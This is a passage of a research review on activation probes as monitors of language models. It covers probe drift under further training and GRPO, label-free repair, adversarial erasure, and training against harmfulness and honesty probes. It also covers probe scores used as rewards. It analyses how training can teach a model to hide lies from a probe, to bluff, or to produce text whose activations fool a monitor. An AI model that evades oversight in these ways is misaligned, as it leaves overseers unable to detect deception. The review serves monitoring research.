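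### Repairing a stale probe without labels

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes failed more completely in small language models. After 1,500 further training steps, probes fitted to the earlier version of a model performed close to chance in all three seeds. Probes also failed in all six transfers between models with different seeds, much as McCann's sparse autoencoder did.

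The information was still there, though, and Dingeto recovered it without any labels. The method needs both versions of the model and a set of inputs x₁, x₂, and so on. Each input gives one activation vector from the old version and one from the new. An affine map, meaning a matrix A plus a shift c, then translates new activations into old ones. The usual way to fit it is to minimise

Σᵢ ‖A · h_new(xᵢ) + c − h_old(xᵢ)‖²,

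after which the old probe reads the translated activations:

z(x) = w · (A · h_new(x) + c) + b.

With about 7,000 pairs, such maps restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases, the three stale ones and the six across seeds. Dingeto analyzed three of the maps to see what kind of movement they were undoing. A rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. Corrections limited to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, and nearly full recovery required a correction in 16 to 64 directions that also stretched or sheared the space. The drift was therefore more complex than the rotations that leave a transformer's outputs unchanged.

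Duan tried the same repair on larger models. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment fixed all of them. Duan's criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the scores are convincing. The personal-information probes started at 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching each input with itself. In a separate check on 42 cases, refitting the probes with labels recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

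If A and c come from ordinary least squares, the repaired scores are exactly those from a regression of the old probe's scores on the new activations. So although the repair is done "without labels", the old probe's scores in effect serve as labels, mistakes included. That's fine for a property of the input, because a harmful prompt is still harmful after the model has changed. It works less well for a property of the model, such as whether it is trying to deceive someone. If the old model was deceptive on an input and the new one isn't, the fit pulls the repaired score towards the old model's behaviour. All of Duan's properties belong to the prompt, so the 111 successes don't cover this case.

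A fresh probe avoids that problem if someone can supply current labels. In another run, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M for 2,000 steps on 131 million tokens of web text. At each checkpoint, Dingeto fitted fresh probes to detect whether certain common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. Their mean AUROC went from 0.768 to 0.770 for one group of words and from 0.796 to 0.793 for another.

### How far a direction can turn before its probe fails

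*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) directly measured how far representations moved under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples several answers to each prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of it that someone else had trained with GRPO on school mathematics, running both on 400 prompts of similar length, half of them mathematics problems and half factual questions.

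For both models, Nabi computed the direction from one class's average activation to the other's at each of the 28 layers. The cosine between the two models' directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.453 across layers. The cosine between the weight vectors of separately fitted probes averaged 0.445. Both cosines were high in the earliest layers, fell to about 0.17 near layer 15, and partly recovered in later layers.

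The activations as a whole changed most at the last layer, whereas the separating direction had turned most in the middle of the network. One minus the cosine between the two models' activations for the same prompt was 0.013 at layer 1, averaged 0.241, and peaked at 0.511 at the last layer.

New probes fitted to the trained model still reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this is weak evidence because a classifier that uses only word frequencies reached 0.991 on the same prompts. Nabi also had only one GRPO checkpoint, with unknown training settings, and did not compare the rotation with that of directions unrelated to the task, so it may be part of a general change of basis.

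Would the old probe have failed? Nabi's figures don't settle this, since they test each direction on the model it came from. A simple model of the activations helps. Suppose both classes have the same spread in every direction, and their averages lie d′ spreads apart. A probe along the line between the averages has an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If training turns that line by an angle θ and the probe stays put, the separation along the probe shrinks to d′ cos θ, and

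AUROC of the frozen probe = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2).

A low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that a probe is broken. At a cosine of 0.45, the AUROC of a probe that starts with d′ = 2 falls from 0.92 to 0.74, which makes it close to useless as a monitor, but the AUROC of one that starts with d′ = 6 falls only from 1.00 to 0.97. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

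This also suggests that Duan's ranking of properties may partly reflect how well the probes separated the classes before fine-tuning. The personal-information probes started at a median AUROC of 0.85 and the dangerous-request probes at 0.99. A turn with a cosine of 0.8 would lower the first by about 0.054 and the second by about 0.018. Across all four properties, the lower the starting AUROC, the more often the probes suffered large drops. Personal information may also occupy directions that fine-tuning displaces easily, as Duan suggests.

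A second GRPO study, *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), did apply old probes to a trained model. It trained Qwen2.5-3B on logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a goal follows from them. The model received a small reward for claiming that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. Under some reward settings, it learned to bluff and recognised at most a fifth of the impossible goals as impossible. A linear probe fitted before the reinforcement learning could still read the true answer from the bluffing model on puzzles with proofs two levels deep.

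A frozen probe for the truth still worked after training had updated every weight and reversed the model's answers. This doesn't contradict Nabi's result, because Nabi measured how far the best direction had turned, not whether an old direction still worked.

### Position, layer and kind of training

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested probes on six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The probes detect whether a German text came from a person or an AI, using representations at two places in the prompt. Laubrock fitted them on one version of each model, applied them to the other, in both directions, and measured the loss in d′.

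The average drop in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth over the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average drop was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts at d′ = 2, a drop of 0.15 lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90, and a drop of 0.7 to 1.9 lowers it to between 0.82 and 0.53.

The text probes' stability is real but easy to overrate. On the textbook summaries, 89% of their scores were at the highest d′ that so few texts can yield, so small losses would not show. Short chat messages left more room, and the largest loss there was 0.16. Laubrock also standardised each version's activations with its own statistics, which removes any constant shift between versions before the probe is applied. Duan did not do this. A probe on the chats' input embeddings, before the first layer, did about as well as probes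 deep in the network, so part of what the text probes read may be vocabulary.

Token position still explains a good deal of the difference between these results. Duan and Nabi both read activations at the last token of the prompt, where Laubrock's probes transferred badly. Post-training usually computes its loss only on the assistant's replies, so the loss affects activations at the user's tokens only through what later tokens draw from them. Dingeto's further training used a language-modelling loss, which is computed at every token and so directly affects activations in the middle of a text.

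Post-training can sometimes change the representations at the tokens of the text a model reads. In Laubrock's second task, models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The base version of OLMo 2 7B did this poorly and the fine-tuned version did it well. Copying only the activations at the statement's tokens from the fine-tuned version into the base version, at layer 12, transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes the statement before it reaches the answer. In another model, Apertus, the same operation never transferred more than 23%.

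A layer's depth is a less useful guide to how far its representations move. Nabi's directions turned most in the middle layers, Laubrock's probes degraded most in the upper third, and Duan's LoRA updates damaged probes at most depths. Only the first few layers look reasonably stable, and many of the properties people want to monitor may not be readable there yet.

The kind and amount of training also matter, but the studies can't separate their effects. Quantisation is meant to preserve what the model computes, and the probes still worked after it. Bottman and Oblomkov's main runs lasted 100 to 160 steps, and Dingeto's lasted 1,500. The runs also used different models, objectives and learning rates, so we can't work out a rate of drift from the step counts.

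Refitted probes lost much less performance than frozen ones, but at the last token, Laubrock's refitted probes still did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts. For Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries, d′ fell by 0.90. Ordinary training can therefore make a property harder to read even for a refitted probe, so a drop in that probe's score does not by itself show that training on probe readings caused the change.

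### Readings from directions that nobody chose

Both kinds of fitted probe are biased measures of how a representation changes during training. A fresh probe's score can stay at 1.00 while the whole representation rotates, because the probe adapts to every rotation. A frozen probe starts with a direction chosen because it worked well, so its score has more room to fall than to rise.

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, propose an observer with neither bias. They draw directions a₁, a₂, and so on at random before training, never adjust them, and track the projections

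qⱼ(x) = aⱼ · h(x).

The directions are chosen without information about the property of interest. If their relation to it changes, the representation has changed relative to these fixed directions. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk call this passive accessibility, as opposed to recoverability, which a fitted probe measures.

They also have a stricter version for the layer just before a final linear readout W. It removes from each direction the part that W can see:

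a⊥ = (I − P) · a, where P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. Moving the activations along a⊥ doesn't change the prediction, so a loss that depends only on the prediction exerts no direct pull along it. The activations can still move that way, because the weights that produce them are changing for other reasons.

The experiments tested how well random projections tracked the difficulty of each example, defined as the finished model's error on it. They used 256 random directions and five seeds on each of three vision tasks. When the task was estimating surface orientation in photographs, the average strength of the rank correlation between a random projection and difficulty rose from 0.131 to 0.192 over training. A curve fitted to one projection explained 2.8% of the variation in difficulty on held-out data at the start and 6.4% at the end. Difficulty also became more accessible from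 random projections when a model learned to fill in missing parts of pictures, but its accessibility stayed near the starting level in image classification.

These effects are small, as expected from single random directions among 128 or more. A low reading is weak evidence that the information is absent, since a fitted probe might find it easily. A rotation can raise or lower passive accessibility without adding or removing information. The evidence comes from small vision models and one property, so it is unclear how well the method works on language models.

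For the observer effect, random directions are most useful for checking side effects. A probe penalty pushes activations along w, and random directions can measure how much the activations move in other directions. The strict version would need w added to W as an extra row, because the penalty makes the loss depend on w · h as well as on Wh. The remaining directions would then affect neither the prediction nor the probe reading, and a difference along them between runs with and without the penalty would be a side effect.

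### The comparison that isolates an observer effect

All of these changes can happen without a probe in training, so only the paired runs that define the observer effect can isolate it. Both runs need the same number of updates, and every measurement must be made on both finished models, at the same layers and token positions.

As in the earlier worked example, if the runs differ only on the frozen probe, the property has mainly moved, and if they differ on fresh linear probes, it has become harder to read. The frozen probe may be useless for long runs. Once drift alone has reduced it to chance, as in Dingeto's models, a penalty can hardly make it worse, so the two runs can look the same however strong the observer effect is.

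Leaving out a probe reward removes both the probe's information and the effect of being rewarded at all. Bottman and Oblomkov used a control that could separate the two. Alongside a reward that depended on a checker, they tested a random reward with the same expected value at the start. A random reward matched to a probe's average score would show how much representations move from noisy reinforcement alone. A further run that rewards the same behaviour using human labels would show how much of the movement comes from the change in behaviour rather than from using a probe.

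One pair of runs is also rarely enough to detect an observer effect. When Duan repeated one safety fine-tuning with three seeds and no probe in training, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024 between seeds. An effect of that size would take several pairs to detect. Reinforcement learning probably needs more pairs, since two runs begin to train on different answers as soon as their samples differ.

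## Penalties whose gradient passes through the probe

Researchers were training networks against probes years before anyone suggested doing it to make language models safer. Many wanted to make a property unreadable, such as the race of a text's author, and they learned not to trust the score of the probe they had trained against. More recently, researchers have used similar losses to change a model's behaviour, hoping that the property stays readable afterwards.

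### Gradient reversal and what it left behind

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the standard tool. They wanted a classifier trained on labelled data from one source to work on data from another, so they needed features that look the same for both. They attached a second classifier that guesses which source an example came from, and put a gradient reversal layer, g, between it and the network:

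g(h) = h on the forward pass, ∂g/∂h = −λ · I on the backward pass.

The second classifier learns to tell the sources apart as usual, but the gradient it passes back to the network is multiplied by −λ, so each update to the network makes the sources harder for the classifier to tell apart. A stop-gradient would multiply by zero instead. The classifier is thus a probe that keeps training while the network trains against it.

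Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied gradient reversal to tweets. They trained a small recurrent network on a simple task, such as predicting whether a tweet is positive or negative. Meanwhile, an updated probe with one hidden layer tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's final state. The network minimised

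L_task − λ · L_probe,

where L_probe is the probe's own classification loss. After training, they froze the network and fitted a fresh probe of the same design on the same tweets.

For sentiment and race, the updated probe had an accuracy of 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, where guessing gives 50%. A fresh probe reached 56.0% on the same network and 64.5% on a network trained without the penalty. The penalty had therefore removed 8.5 of the 14.5 points above chance, although it appeared to have removed all of them when measured with the updated probe. The penalty had less effect on age, where a fresh probe's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 57.3%.

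The gap surprised Elazar and Goldberg, who tested several explanations and remedies. Fresh probes also beat chance on tweets from the training set, so overfitting was not the cause. Periodically restarting the updated probe from new weights didn't help. Neither did training it alone for a while before its gradient reached the network, which counts against the idea that the probe was lagging behind. Training against five probes at once brought the fresh probe down to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn its task.

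Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give a reason why even a well-trained probe can fail in this role. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if the unwanted feature helps predict the task label on the examples closest to the task classifier's boundary, a representation that keeps some of the feature has a lower combined loss than one that keeps none. Training will therefore favor the representation that keeps some of the feature, and the probe's accuracy won't reveal this because it is the same for both.

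Some of the leak may have been an artefact of the data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiments on networks that predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The fresh probes generalised poorly to new tweets, even from the same source, and so did probes of a network trained without any penalty. The gender and age data came from only 436 Twitter users, so the probes could have learned individuals' writing habits. For sentiment and race, however, Elazar and Goldberg had reported an accuracy of 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that the network had never seen, so a real leak probably remained there.

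These networks are tiny by current standards, and their numerical results are now mostly of historical interest. Elazar and Goldberg's more lasting advice is to ignore the score of the probe used in training and check with a new probe, preferably on unseen data.

### Exact erasure and its limits

Gradient reversal does not guarantee that a probe can no longer predict the class. *LEACE* (2023) guarantees this for linear probes by editing the activations directly instead of training the network. Its central theorem is that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear probe's average score over a class is w · (class mean) + b, which is then the same for every class. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with that average cannot raise a convex loss such as the log loss or the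 hinge loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

For a property with two classes, let δ be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The smallest affine edit that makes the means equal, measured by mean squared distance, is

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ].

This removes a single direction. With more classes it removes more, but far fewer than the older procedure of fitting a probe, projecting out its direction and repeating. To erase 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the older procedure removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than the best constant guess.

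Two classes can have equal means and still be distinguishable. In the earlier worked example, the non-linear recoding gave both classes the same mean, and a quadratic probe still separated them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative, as measured by AUROC. Suppose that along some direction every negative scores 0, nine positives in ten score 1, and the tenth scores −9. Both classes average 0, so the best weight for a probe fitted to that score with hinge or log loss is zero. Yet the AUROC of the raw score is 0.9, and a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. A property can therefore stay readable along a single direction even when a newly trained linear probe fails to find it.

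*LEACE* edits a network after training, so it does not show whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to get around it with a non-linear code.

### A probe penalty on language models

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, tests probe penalties on three much larger models. Two of them would answer harmful requests before this training. One is Llama 3 8B Instruct after "abliteration", an edit that removes the directions associated with refusing. The other is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. The third, Qwen3-14B, reasons before it answers, and the researchers trained it to be more honest.

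They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign completions from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled answers. Every token takes the label of its completion, with y = +1 for harmful and y = −1 for benign, and the probe minimises the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − y · z(h)).

This loss is zero once a token lies on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of 1.

The simplest detector is a single linear probe. A multi-facet detector has K sets of weights and flags a token if any of its K scores is above zero, so the activations that count as benign form a polytope, a region with up to K flat sides. The researchers also tried non-linear versions, which first pass the activations through a small encoder. They mainly compared the single linear probe with a non-linear detector that has 16 facets.

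At each training step, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The detector scores the activations at every token t of these answers, and the model's update reduces

L = average over t of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ).

The probe penalty applies only to tokens that score above −1, and it pushes their activations along the probe's direction toward a lower score. The KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model, but only on ordinary instructions. Training updates LoRA adapters at every layer, while the harmfulness probe reads only layer 19.

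Gradient reversal pushes the two classes towards each other, which trains the network to make them indistinguishable. The hinge penalty instead pushes all of the model's own text towards the benign side, whichever prompt it answers, and nothing in the loss rewards mixing harmful and benign activations. This difference affects what remains in the representations after training. If the classes did become inseparable, the best weights for a refitted linear probe would be zero, and its penalty would stop pushing the activations.

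The researchers compared a frozen probe with two ways of refitting it. After every change to the model, they trained an updated probe further from its current weights, for 2,000 steps if it was a single probe and 500 if it had 16 facets. For a retrained probe, they fitted a new one from scratch each time. Every refit used the same supplied BeaverTails completions, passed through the current version of the model.

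### Frozen and updated probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of detector. The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which uses a language model to score answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and specific help). Training had mostly shifted the activations across the fixed boundary, as in the translation described in the first section, and the models still complied with harmful requests.

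Refitting the probe changed the result. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 requests from ClearHarm, which was not used for training or for choosing which version of each model to keep. It also gives the AUROC of a fresh linear probe at its best layer, measured on BeaverTails completions not used to fit the probe.

| Model and regime | Linear probe: harmfulness | Linear probe: fresh AUROC | 16 facets: harmfulness | 16 facets: fresh AUROC |
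|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B before training | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Updated | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Retrained | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The rows before training also serve as the control runs needed to identify an observer effect. Without the probe loss, the only loss is the KL penalty, which starts at its minimum of zero, so a control run would stay at the original model. Differences from the first row of each block are therefore observer effects, apart from measurement noise. The effect on behaviour is large when the probe is refitted, and the effect on a fresh probe's AUROC is between −0.04 and +0.01. With 250 test examples per class,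 a single AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.016.

The AUROC columns hardly differ between the regimes. A fresh probe reads harmfulness equally well from the Mistral model that still complies with most requests and from the one that almost never does. Refitting the probe during training changed the behaviour, but it wasn't needed to keep harmfulness readable, since that also happened with frozen probes. An auditor with only the fresh probes' scores could not tell which model had improved.

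When all the activations shift together, a refitted boundary shifts with them, so the score of the model's own text falls only if its activations become more like those of the supplied benign text. This can happen if the model writes benign text, or harmful text whose activations don't resemble those of the supplied harmful text. The StrongREJECT judge scores the text, not the activations, and its scores fell by 71% to 99% with refitted probes, so most of the improvement must come from what the models write.

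The representation also changed by more than a translation, which would not have required the probes to turn. Over training, the refitted linear probes turned by up to about 90° from their initial direction. Some of that turn may come from the fitting, since many directions can separate 1,500 completions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Whether the probe is refitted clearly matters, but the finer comparisons are less certain. On Llama, the updated regime beat the retrained one with 16 facets and lost to it with a single probe, so gaps of that size could easily be differences between runs. Neither varying the number of facets from 1 to 64 on Mistral nor replacing the hinge penalty with cross-entropy made much difference.

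These results support Nanda's guess that refitting would make training more effective. He also feared that refitting could make a property harder to probe at all. The fresh probes gave little evidence of this, though some later layers became harder to probe in the retrained regime. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, the earlier workshop version of the study, reported that a fresh probe still separated the classes at every layer.

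However, the conditions favoured the method. The harmfulness runs lasted only 50 updates, or about 800 answers from the model. More importantly, no part of the loss rewarded harmful answers, so the models could stop giving them without losing reward. Reward hacking would be a harder case because the unwanted behaviour earns reward. When a toy network was forced to use a penalised feature, it made the feature hard to read at the penalised layer, but the feature stayed readable at later layers. The researchers leave open whether the method is robust under stronger optimisation.

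### Honesty under pressure

For Qwen3-14B, the researchers fitted the probes on examples from Liars' Bench in which a model follows an instruction to deceive. They applied the penalty at layers 20 to 35 for 30 updates, then tested the trained model on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked plainly. In one item, a system prompt makes the model a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology, and a user asks whether members have targeted critics. The original model answered no in this role but yes without it. After training against a linear probe, it answered yes in both cases.

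The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with the single linear probe, to 0.70 with the non-linear 16-facet detector and to 0.75 with a linear multi-facet detector. Average performance on general benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. The answers remained coherent, and those that improved typically did so by challenging a false premise or admitting something the original model had concealed.

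These figures are probably somewhat too high. In each run, the researchers chose the most honest of up to 30 versions using the same 100 questions they report the score on. With 100 questions, a score near one half has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of many versions tends to score high partly by luck. This luck could explain part of the 16-point gain from the single probe, but probably not most of the 28-point gain. The shift from instructed deception to MASK also makes the result more convincing, because the model became more honest under a kind of pressure that was absent from the probe's training examples.

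### What replaced the harmful answers

In the harmfulness results, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected models with updated probes. Many answers redirected the request without saying so. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that in cooking a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish, and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content, such as a program with functions that don't exist.

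Much of the output was broken, particularly from Mistral. Some answers kept repeating one sentence, and one reply to a request for fake customer reviews counted upwards from 1 without writing any reviews. StrongREJECT gives such text low scores because the text doesn't help anyone do harm. A fall from 0.73 to 0.01 therefore shows that the model stopped giving answers that could help someone do harm, but not that it learned to handle the requests well.

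This happens because the probe penalty is low for any text whose activations fall on the benign side, whether or not the text makes sense. The KL penalty would discourage nonsense, but it applies only to ordinary instructions, so no term in the loss encourages coherent answers to harmful prompts. The researchers kept only versions with at least 95% of the original average score on three general benchmarks, but these consist of ordinary questions and so don't reveal the problem.

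An answer can also be low in harmfulness and still be one that nobody would want a model to give. For example, when asked for ways to push a person towards suicide, the model called it a wonderful topic and then listed ways to support someone at risk. The workshop version's title uses the phrase "natural refusals", which describes this mixture too favourably.

For comparison, direct preference optimisation, which uses no probe, reduced Mistral's harmfulness to 0.15 but Llama's only to 0.52 with 750 pairs of answers from BeaverTails. When all the methods used the same pairs on Mistral, probe training combined low harmfulness with general performance better on smaller sets, and the methods were about equal with 5,000 pairs. Probe penalties seem to work well with little labelled data, even if they don't specify what form the answer should take.

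To test how firmly the new behaviour had taken hold, the researchers tried to undo it in two ways. One was abliteration, the edit that had originally removed Llama's refusals. It changed the harmfulness of the models with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07, but raised that of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. This makes sense because a model that rarely refuses doesn't depend on the directions for refusing.

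Ordinary fine-tuning was far more damaging. The researchers trained the Llama models for 75 updates on 400 conversations with no harmful content. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model with an updated 16-facet detector, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 in the standard Llama model. The researchers suggest that the new training overrides the small LoRA update that held the safe behaviour, but they haven't tested this. A developer who applies a probe penalty and then trains the model on anything else would have to check its behaviour again.

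### Whether a surviving signal makes a usable monitor

Elazar and Goldberg counted it as a failure when a fresh probe could still read race from their networks, but in the September study it counts as a success when one can still read harmfulness. Both judgments make sense given their purposes. Someone who wants to keep race out of a hiring decision must consider every classifier that could be fitted to the activations, because a single one that works disproves the claim of privacy. Someone who monitors a model needs only one working probe, but it must work on the outputs in which the model does what training was meant to stop.

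The evidence for monitoring falls short of that. Fresh linear probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty on the selected models with updated probes, close to the scores before training. The study notes that this agrees with what Wehner and Fritz found for toxicity, and presents it as evidence against Zvi's rule. But these scores come from labelled text supplied to the trained model as if the model had written it. They show that probes can still detect harmful or deceptive text in the model's activations when the text is supplied, but not what the activations look like when the model produces such text itself.

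A harmfulness probe may score well on supplied text without needing much from the model. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* followed such directions through the training of OLMo, an open language model, using harmful and ordinary prompts. The directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including ones close to random initialisation. A network that has learned almost nothing can hardly have a concept of harm, so the directions probably picked up differences in wording. Consistent with this, a fresh probe in the September study gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe for a "bomb" dessert. The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but a probe that had only learned the word would do the same.

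Selection can also make a probe miss a larger share of a model's harmful answers, even if the representation of harm doesn't change. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and a probe flags 80 of them. Training against the probe eliminates 76 of the flagged answers and none of the others. The model now gives 24 harmful answers, of which the probe flags 4, or 17%. On a fixed set of supplied answers, the same probe still flags 80%. Refitting it on that set wouldn't help, because the set contains no more of the kind of answer the probe misses than before.

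Small losses in AUROC can also matter more to a monitor than they appear to. If scores follow the simple normal model used earlier, with d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), a monitor that may flag only 1% of harmless text catches a share

Φ(d′ − 2.33)

of the harmful text. That share is 25% at an AUROC of 0.88 and 19% at 0.85. The detector was weak by this standard before training began, and the loss of 0.03 cost it about a quarter of its catches.

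For dishonesty, the high scores depend on the kind of lie. On examples from MASK, the fresh probes scored only 0.72 and 0.69 after training. The penalty didn't cause this, since the score before training was 0.73, but the monitor was weak on the same benchmark where the behaviour improved. Anyone who reads harmful text can see that it is harmful, but they may not be able to spot a lie, so a monitor of activations has more to contribute on dishonesty and its failures there are harder to notice.

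A direct test would use the trained models' remaining failures. After training, between 25% and 37% of Qwen's answers on MASK still contradicted its stated beliefs, and the benchmark identifies these answers without a probe. Fresh probes fitted on supplied lies could score them alongside the honest answers. For harmfulness, the frozen runs offer the larger sample, because those models still write plenty of harmful text after training has moved that text's score across the boundary.

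## Probe scores used as rewards or preference labels

Many people expect a probe reward to change representations less than a probe penalty does, because the reward gives the training algorithm only a number for each answer. How much less depends partly on whether the probe reads the model being trained. If it does, its score for the same text can change when the weights change.

### The term that standard training drops

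Let a model with weights θ write an answer y to a prompt x with probability π(y | x). The reward combines a task score, which depends only on the text, with a probe score z read from the model's own activations h:

R(x, y, θ) = R_task(x, y) − λ · z(h(x, y, θ)).

Training tries to raise the expected reward, J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y, θ), summed over all possible answers. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms, with all gradients taken with respect to θ:

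∇J = E[R · ∇log π(y | x)] − λ · E[∇z(h(x, y, θ))].

The first term makes answers that earn high rewards more likely. The second term lowers the probe's score on the answers the model already gives, and it is exactly the gradient of a probe penalty on the model's own text.

Standard implementations compute only the first term. They treat the reward as a constant and multiply it by ∇log π, which drops the term containing the reward's own derivative. This normally loses nothing, because a reward such as a unit test result doesn't depend on the weights once the model has written the text. But a probe score read from the live model still depends on the weights, so the dropped term is part of the gradient.

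In the earlier toy model with two weights, a controls behaviour, so that the model lies with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and r controls only how a lie shows up in the activations. The probe scores r on a lie and 0 on an honest answer, so the expected penalty is λpr. The exact gradient lowers a at a rate of λrp(1 − p) and r at a rate of λp. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, these rates are 0.25λ and 0.5λ, and 80% of the first step's reduction in the penalty comes from lowering r, which hides lies from the probe. The standard update lowers a at the same rate but leaves r unchanged, because log π doesn't contain r.

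This happens because the model's weights are the same for every answer in a batch, so two answers to a prompt can get different rewards only if their text differs. The model represents a given text the same way throughout the batch, and the rewards therefore can't favor one representation of that text over another. Checkpoints from different points in training can represent the same text differently. A developer who saves many of them and keeps the one with the best probe scores can therefore select for particular representations, even though no gradient passes through the probe.

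### What pressure remains

Selection still favours the lies that the probe misses, even without training or any change in how the model represents lies. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes an experiment on a robot policy in which the reward came from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Without any training, selecting among the policy's candidate actions gave much higher internal rewards than choosing at random, but according to the paper's subtitle, these rewards didn't improve the robot's success.

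The activations move too, as a side effect. Suppose one update raises the probability of an answer y in proportion to its advantage A, which is its reward minus the average for its group. To first order, with step size η, the probe's score on some other text y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

Δz(x′, y′) ≈ η · A · [∇z(x′, y′) · ∇log π(y | x)].

The bracket is rarely zero, since both gradients involve the same weights. Its value depends on how the network happens to share those weights, and nothing in the update pushes it towards a lower score. Ordinary reinforcement learning causes drift in the same way.

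The probe used for the reward enters this formula only through A. Two runs that start from the same weights and give the same advantages to the same answers therefore make identical updates, whether the advantages came from a probe or from human raters. So when developers replace another source of rewards with a probe, any observer effect has to begin with answers that the two score differently. Those differences in score can still lead to large differences between the trained models, because each update changes which answers the model writes next.

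Wehner and Fritz note in their review of related work that models can learn to evade some kinds of probe when they are rewarded for the behaviour itself that the probe flags.

### Whether detaching the probe only slows the damage

People who have publicly debated detached probes, which pass no gradient, mostly accept this algebra but draw different conclusions from it. Defenders of the method argue, as the first section explained, that a reward does not push a model to rotate its activations while its outputs stay the same. They therefore expect the method to fail by producing misleading text, rather than the disguised activations that probe penalties produce.

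One critic replies that reinforcement learning exists to optimise things that have no usable gradient. On this view, detaching the probe makes the optimisation slower and noisier, but the model can still learn to lie without setting off the probe. The critic also argues that policy can't be separated from representation, because activations produce the text and the model reads that text back in, which shapes later activations. Training would therefore reinforce any combination of text and activations that earns more reward and avoids detection.

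The critic argues that slow learning also has a drawback. A probe penalty might remove a detected lie almost at once, whereas a reward removes it gradually, which gives the model more time to explore. The critic wouldn't be reassured even by a probe that missed only one sampled lie in 10,000 answers, because after reinforcement learning, models can reliably do things they could hardly do in 10,000 attempts before it. The critic accepts that the two methods can lead to different outcomes, and that a probe would be safe if the model never sampled a lie that the probe missed.

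The mathematics of the KL penalty helps to judge the 10,000-to-one case. If the reward depends only on the text and the KL penalty has strength β, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is the reference model. Suppose an undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth. At β = 0.1, its odds against the truth rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A lie that starts at one in 10,000 ends up about twice as common as the truth. At β = 0.2 the factor is only 148, and the lie stays below 2% of answers. So the critic can be right about where training leads at one setting and wrong at another that looks similar.

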